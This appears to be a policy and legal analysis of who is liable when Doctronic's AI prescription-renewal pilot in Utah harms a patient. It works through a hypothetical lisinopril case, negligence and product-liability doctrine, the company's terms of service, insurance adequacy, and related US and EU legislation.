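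A nurse practitioner remains the same person after her licensing exam, but an update may make software different from the version that was tested. She also has a reason to be careful in each case, because she could lose her licence and her career. That threat can influence software only through the company that owns it.

One advantage of licensing software is that a regulator could test it on 10,000 hidden cases before each update, which would be impossible with a person. This favours a licence for a particular version, task and group of patients, with a new test after each significant change. Such a licence would be more like an FDA authorisation than a nurse's registration.

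If a board suspended the software's licence, every patient who relied on it would lose their prescriber at once, including some with only a few tablets left. When a nurse practitioner is suspended, her colleagues can usually see her patients. Before receiving a licence, the company would therefore need an agreement with enough human prescribers to take over if the software were suspended.

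## Who is responsible when a patient is harmed

A patient who has been harmed needs a clinician to look after her, and she may also want a licensing board to investigate and somebody to pay. Each depends on a different kind of responsibility. Clinical duty is the duty to care for the patient, including following up her test results. Professional discipline is a board's power to warn, restrict or remove a clinician. Suspending a licence can protect future patients but does not help the one already harmed. Legal liability is the obligation to pay for harm, and a court can impose it on a company as well as a person.

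In telemedicine, the clinician who treats the patient usually owes the patient a duty of care and faces any discipline. The clinician is also liable for negligence, generally along with an employer. In automated care, software makes the decision, a physician who may never see the case signs for it, and a company runs the service.

### An automated renewal that goes wrong

Suppose Doctronic's pilot has reached its last stage, in which physicians read only a sample of renewals. A 67-year-old woman asks for another 90 days of lisinopril. When the software asks about blood tests, she replies that her recent ones were normal. She believes this, but they showed poor kidney function, and she never heard the voicemail her doctor's office left. Lisinopril can raise potassium, especially in people with weak kidneys. The software renews the prescription, and no physician reads the case. Five weeks later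 she is in intensive care because her potassium is high enough to disturb her heartbeat.

The patient's regular doctor, who first prescribed the lisinopril, still had a clinical duty to her and should probably have done more than leave one message. The doctor could reply that without the renewal, the patient would have run out of tablets and called the office.

The prescriber of record has never heard of her, but under Doctronic's *Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, she has a physician-patient relationship with that physician. Each renewal "constitutes the practice of medicine by that physician", whether or not the physician reviews it. She therefore wouldn't have to argue that the physician owed her a duty. Showing what the physician did wrong is harder, because a physician who had read the case would have seen the same reassuring answer and might have approved the renewal.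 She has a better claim if the physician set or accepted a protocol that relies on patients' word about their blood tests.

The pharmacist received a prescription that looked like all the patient's earlier ones, and would be at fault mainly if the pharmacy's own records showed a danger, such as potassium tablets. But the prescription carries a notice that AI generated it, and the patient's lawyer might argue that this called for extra care. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, the law firm Quarles also asks whether such a renewal is valid in other states. Doctronic largely avoids that question by requiring both the patient and the pharmacy to be in Utah.

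The company, Doctronic, is the most obvious target. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and leaves patients free to seek any legal remedy from the company. Doctronic could have designed the software to ask for a copy of the patient's results.

If the software runs on another company's language model, that company has a good defence, because a supplier is not usually liable for a sound component in someone else's badly designed product. The model interpreted the patient's answer correctly. Her claim against the supplier would be stronger if she had typed that she was still waiting for her results and the model had recorded them as normal.

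She made an honest mistake, but a jury could still find her partly at fault. Under Utah law, each defendant pays only its own share. A jury might divide a loss of $500,000 like this:

| Party | Share of fault | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 45% | $225,000 |
| Regular doctor | 20% | $100,000 |
| Prescriber of record | 10% | $50,000 |
| Patient | 25% | $125,000, which she bears herself |

If Doctronic could not pay its share of the damages, she could not collect that share from the doctors. If the jury assigned her 50% or more of the fault, she would receive nothing. Doctronic's terms specify New York law, under which her fault would reduce her award but never bar it, so the lawyers might first argue about which state's rule applies.

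The terms could also expose a patient to liability for an honest mistake. Patients must compensate Doctronic for claims that arise from knowingly false answers, which seems fair, but also for claims that arise from a "material breach" of the terms. The terms forbid patients to give "false or incorrect information", with no exception for honest mistakes, so a lawyer could argue that a mistaken answer is a material breach. This argument would probably fail, since patients do not have to cover the company's own negligence, but Doctronic could easily remove the doubt.

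The patient could not recover anything from the state of Utah. FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-302. Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2025) provides that the state is not responsible for claims arising from a company's participation in the scheme.

### The same patient on a video visit

Now suppose she books a video visit with one of Doctronic's affiliated physicians and gives the same answer. By booking, she authorises the physician to retrieve her records through the networks that hospitals and clinics use to share them, so the physician may be able to find the abnormal result quickly. A physician who doesn't look for it is negligent if a reasonable physician would have looked.

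The physician's medical group would probably be liable too. Doctronic describes itself in this setting as a technology platform and gives the physician and the group sole responsibility for the care. This weakens the patient's claim against the company, unless, for example, its software left the result out of a summary. The model supplier is hardly relevant to liability, and the pharmacist, the patient's regular doctor and the patient are in much the same position as before.

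| | Video visit | Automated renewal in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical duty | Treating physician | Prescriber of record, who may not know the patient exists |
| Professional discipline | Treating physician | Perhaps nobody |
| Legal liability | Physician and medical group | Physician, medical group and company, in uncertain shares |

The video case is simpler because one person made the decision, had access to the result and can testify about why they didn't check it. After the automated renewal, the physician can say they never saw the case, and the company can say its software followed a protocol the state had accepted.

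### What the patient would have to prove

To win a negligence claim, a patient must prove that the defendant owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care, and caused her a real loss by doing so. In a malpractice case, another clinician usually has to testify about what a reasonable clinician would have done.

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The patient would have to prove that the employee was negligent while doing the employer's work. The doctrine applies more readily to a salaried physician than to an independent contractor, and it doesn't fit software, which is not an employee. A court could instead treat the software's error as the company's own. A Canadian tribunal did so in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

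In a product liability claim, the patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Under strict liability, she does not have to show that anyone was careless. If she claims the design was defective, many courts ask her to show that the company could feasibly have used a safer one. She could point to the state's own proposal to require a blood test on file for chlorthalidone, another blood pressure medicine.

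She could also claim that Doctronic failed to warn her. The maker of a prescription drug or device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who then decides what the patient needs to know. That rule makes little sense if no doctor reads the case, so the company would probably have to warn her itself.

The law is unsettled on whether software counts as a product, because the traditional definition covers physical goods. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court ruled on the question.

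A company could reply that its software provides a medical service, which might help it defeat a product liability claim but would make malpractice harder to deny. Doctronic's executives take roughly this view when they argue that the states, not the FDA, should regulate them. A company that stays outside the FDA's process also gives up a possible defense, because the agency's strictest form of approval blocks many state lawsuits against a device's maker.

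### The standard of care for software

Each side would call experts. The patient's experts could cite the letter in which the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires reassessment. Doctronic's could cite the reply from the Utah Department of Commerce, which described the pilot as "already operating safely at the standard of care". But the department based that description on a physician reviewing every renewal, which would no longer happen by the pilot's last stage.

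Many human doctors would have accepted her answer. But software could check every patient's record in seconds, which a doctor working through a queue cannot do, so a court might reasonably hold the software to a higher standard.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. In a hypothetical example, requiring a recent kidney test result costs $5 per prescription renewal and prevents one $200,000 injury in every 10,000 renewals. The requirement prevents an expected $20 of harm per renewal, so leaving it out would be negligent.

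But suppose the requirement also causes one patient in 20 to go without tablets, with an average health harm of $400 to each of them. This adds $20 to the burden, for a total of $25, and the company could reasonably leave the requirement out. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy made a similar argument when it recommended encouraging access to health records without requiring it. Doctronic could avoid most of this added burden by requiring the result only from patients who have a record to retrieve. The woman in this case had a record, so her best argument seems to be that Doctronic should have required the result from patients like her.

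### Utah's answer

In its FAQ, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes three protections for patients who are harmed. Every prescription goes out under a physician's name and licence. Before enrolling anyone, a company must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that explicitly covers AI decisions. Its terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

The agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 contains no clause on insurance or disclaimers, and neither appears in the FAQ's list of later changes. The Office may have added these requirements under a clause that lets it impose further safeguards. If so, publishing them would help patients and their lawyers.

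The same agreement weakens the protection that the physician's name provides. In Clause 15D, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to enforce conduct rules against a physician who is only the named prescriber. The FAQ doesn't list this clause among the changes either, so it appears to be unchanged. The woman on lisinopril could sue the prescriber of record, but she could not expect the Division to discipline that physician for lending their name.

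The promise may be narrower than it looks. It covers a physician who acts "solely by being the named prescriber", but Doctronic's terms describe renewals as issued under that physician's protocol. A physician who wrote or approved the protocol did more than serve as the named prescriber, so the Division could argue that the clause doesn't protect them. The clause does protect a physician who had no part in the protocol, but it is hard to see how that physician is supervising anything, so the state should amend the clause.

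Clinical duty has a similar gap. According to the Office's status page, Doctronic's doctors will follow up with patients "as needed". In this case the software recorded normal results, so a doctor would have had no sign that follow-up was needed.

### A name without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, though they had little control over it. A prescriber of record could easily end up in this position. If software issues 2,000 prescription renewals a month in one physician's name and makes one harmful mistake in 2,000, 12 patients a year could sue that physician. Few doctors face so many claims in a career. Even if the company's insurer pays, a malpractice payment on a physician's behalf is recorded in a federal database that hospitals and licensing boards consult.

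Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that supports suspending the pilot, describes a "dangerous discrepancy" in which clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. It wants prescribing to remain attributable to a physician.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that naming a physician gives a patient somebody to hold accountable. A physician has a licence, an insurer and a duty that courts already understand, whereas a patient who could sue only a company might spend years arguing about whether software is a product. A physician who risks being sued also has a reason to refuse to sign off on a bad system.

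Holding a physician responsible makes sense if the physician can change the protocol, see error reports and stop the software. A physician without those powers can only resign, and the company can find a replacement. Holding that physician to account might get the patient some money, but it wouldn't make later renewals safer. Utah's FAQ requires a name and a licence on each prescription but doesn't mention any power for the physician to stop the service.

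### Doctronic's disclaimers

In March 2026, Michelle Mello of Stanford raised concerns about accountability because Doctronic's terms disclaimed liability for harm caused by its products, Stanford Health Policy reports. An early version, Doctronic's *Terms of Service* (2024), warned that the chatbot was "frequently incorrect", excluded damages for "loss of life", and in one clause limited the company's total liability to one dollar. Users in places that did not allow these limits were "forbidden" to use the service. That version predates the Utah pilot, and Doctronic may have changed its terms before Mello wrote.

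The company later separated the Utah service from its free chatbot. The State of Utah's slides for the Medical Licensing Board list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. By June 2026, Doctronic's *Terms of Service* had a separate section for Utah renewals, and the November version goes into more detail.

| | Free chatbot, November 2026 | Utah renewals, November 2026 |
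|---|---|---|
| Relationship with a physician | None | Yes, with the prescriber of record |
| Most that Doctronic agrees to pay | Nothing under one clause; under another, $200 or six months' payments, whichever is greater | The limits of the applicable insurance |
| "As is" disclaimer | Applies | Does not apply |

Mello's criticism is therefore largely out of date for the renewals but still applies to the chatbot. If the woman had asked the chatbot whether to keep taking lisinopril and followed bad advice, Doctronic would owe her almost nothing under its terms.

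A court might not enforce those terms in full. American courts have often refused to let hospitals and doctors escape liability for negligence through a form the patient signed in advance, partly because a sick person can't bargain. It is unclear whether they would extend this protection to someone using a free chatbot presented as an information tool.

The terms for renewals still limit how a patient can bring a claim. Unless she opts out in writing within 30 days of registering or agreeing to the terms, she must take most claims to a private arbitrator and may not join with other patients, even if the software made the same mistake with all of them. She keeps her legal claims, as the state promises, but loses the right to a jury trial.

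### Whether the insurance would be enough

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The company's terms cap what it agrees to pay at the policy's limits but do not state those limits.

Software errors are harder to insure than doctors' errors because one fault can injure many people at once. A common American malpractice policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a company had that coverage and one fault caused 50 injuries costing $500,000 each, the losses would total $25 million and the policy would pay 12% of them.

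Self-insurance is riskier for patients because their compensation depends on the company's finances. Babylon became insolvent and Forward closed abruptly. An injured patient of such a company could wait a long time for a small payment. Utah could require companies to carry a minimum level of coverage that rises with their number of patients, and to set aside money for claims made after they close.

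Utah could go further, because its definition of regulatory mitigation includes restitution to users, according to the National Law Review. An agreement might therefore require the company to compensate patients for certain injuries without proof of fault. Doctronic's agreement does not, but such a term would help the woman on lisinopril more than a physician's name would, because she could be paid without first showing which of several parties was careless.

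### Developers, doctors, legislators and courts

A few developers accept liability voluntarily, as Digital Diagnostics does by contract for its eye-screening software. Accepting liability is easier for a test with two possible results and an agreed way to check them than for prescription renewals, where the outcome depends partly on what patients remember. But if a company is not confident enough to pay for its software's mistakes, that is a reason to doubt that the software should work unsupervised.

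American Medical Association policy has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it, with suitable insurance. The association represents doctors, who would benefit from this rule, but the argument is sound. The developer can test the software, see errors across all patients and correct them, while the physician named on a prescription often can't. Utah's arrangement only partly follows this principle, since the company can be sued but a physician could also share the blame.

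Two US Senate bills take different approaches to the liability of AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over AI that doctors and other professionals use at work, if the developers disclose how the AI works and where it fails. A company might argue that a prescriber of record counts as such a professional even if they never open the case. Neither bill appears to have become law.

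Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who develop or use AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A European Union directive treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

No court appears to have decided a case about harm from an automated prescription. Mello told Marketplace in June that the courts had not settled the company's responsibility, mostly because no one had brought the question to them. Arbitration could leave it unsettled, since an arbitrator's private decision does not bind later courts.

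The first court case might also depend on whether the pilot is legal. The University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah’s first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal* reports that Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen raised serious questions about this in the New England Journal of Medicine. A patient's lawyer could use a breach of federal law as evidence of negligence. Doctronic must report any legal action over the pilot to the state within 30 days of the agreement's end, so the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy should learn of the first claim even if it never reaches a public court.

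### What consent can shift to the patient

Before a renewal, the patient must select "I agree" after reading the disclosures that Utah requires, none of which covers medical risk. For video visits, Doctronic's terms list the risks of remote care, including that the physician may have incomplete records. Their section on Utah renewals has no such list, although missing records are at least as dangerous there.

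Consent can shift some risks to the patient. If she takes lisinopril knowing that it sometimes causes a cough, and she develops one, nobody has wronged her. If she refuses to let the software retrieve her record after being told why her kidney result matters, a jury could fairly assign her a larger share of the fault. She is also responsible for answering the software's questions honestly.

A patient who agrees to use an AI service cannot take over the company's duty to design the software carefully, because she cannot judge the design. Her agreement does not cover careless design, just as consent to surgery does not cover the surgeon's mistakes. It also carries less weight if she has no doctor and her only alternative is to stop taking her tablets.

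When a warning appears and how it is worded matter more than whether it is somewhere in the terms. When the woman replied that her tests were normal, the software could have shown a warning that it had no access to the results, that lisinopril can be dangerous for people with weak kidneys, and that a physician could check if she was unsure. It would be reasonable to hold her partly responsible if she had guessed after that warning, but much less reasonable to do so because she clicked "I agree" several screens earlier.
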